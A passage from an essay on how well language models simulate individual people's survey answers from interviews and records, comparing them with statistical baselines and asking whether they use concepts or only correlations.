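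The twins did much better on ten questions about which policies people support than on 29 other questions. They recovered question-specific differences accounting for 13.4% of the variation around the average on the policy questions and 0.4% on the others, though people's answers were about as stable on both sets. The descriptions may have contained more about politics, or the model may have been better at using the political information. An ordinary regression predicted 15% of the variation from the same records, compared with 5% for the language model, but the regression could also learn from other people's answers to the question.

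This helps explain why interviews worked well for the General Social Survey. Park and colleagues estimate that an interview contains the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gives some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. A model predicting Paul's choice in the lottery would presumably do best with an interview that covered luck, winning and card games.

Training a model on people's answers can make a simulated population more realistic overall but its individual members less accurate. After this training, the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the question-specific differences the model recovered fell from 4.3% of the variation to 1.7%. The simulated people disagreed with each other about as much as real people do, but the model assigned the unusual opinions to the wrong people. *Who are you?* (2026) describes this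 kind of failure as matching the population but not the person.

### Concepts or correlations

Suppose a model correctly predicts that Paul will leave the lottery money with the winner. It may have inferred from his interview that he thinks of a lottery as a card game. Or it may have used only the fact that he wants lower taxes, since people who want lower taxes often leave the money with the winner. These two inferences would lead to different predictions if the winner had fixed the draw. Paul would call that cheating and want the money moved, but a model that relied on his view of taxes would still predict that he would leave it.

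A program can predict survey answers well without using their meaning, so surveys can't easily show whether it uses meaning. The method that copies the answers of similar people only counts matching statements, yet on coarse statements it came within about one point of the language model trained on the survey. In the study by Park and colleagues, decision trees, a conventional statistical method, reached 72.6% on the General Social Survey, while Opus reached 72.8% with both the interview and the survey answers.

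These statistical methods need other people's answers to the same question, so they would be useless for a case nobody has considered. A language model can attempt one, but training it on people's answers doesn't reliably help with new questions. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science studies. It explained 7.6% of the variation around the average answers in those studies. In 40 new studies it explained only 0.7%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary model without the training. The training apparently taught it patterns in particular questions rather than anything more general about people.

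The interviews provide better evidence that models use concepts. Park and colleagues give the example of a participant who mentions being enrolled in school. The model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job, and therefore no supervisor at work. That inference takes more than matching answers, but it relies on concepts of "student" and "job" that nearly everybody shares. The example doesn't show that a model could learn a concept that only one person has.

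Opinions are also more strongly correlated in simulated people than in real ones. Across pairs of survey questions, the average correlation was 0.12 for the participants, 0.36 for simulations based on demographics and 0.21 for those based on interviews and survey answers. A machine that relied on the simulations would overestimate how often Paul's views on one subject follow from his views on another. But these are correlations across people, so, like those behind Schwartz's circle, they can't show how any single person's opinions are related.

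A more direct test would be to have the model predict Paul's similarity judgments. Researchers could ask it whether he would find the lottery more like a card game or more like sharing sweets, then ask Paul the same question. They could also change one feature of the lottery at a time, such as whether the draw was honest, and check whether the model's predictions change when his choices do. If the model predicted his similarity judgments correctly but still got his choices wrong, it would probably represent his concepts roughly correctly but misestimate how much he cares.
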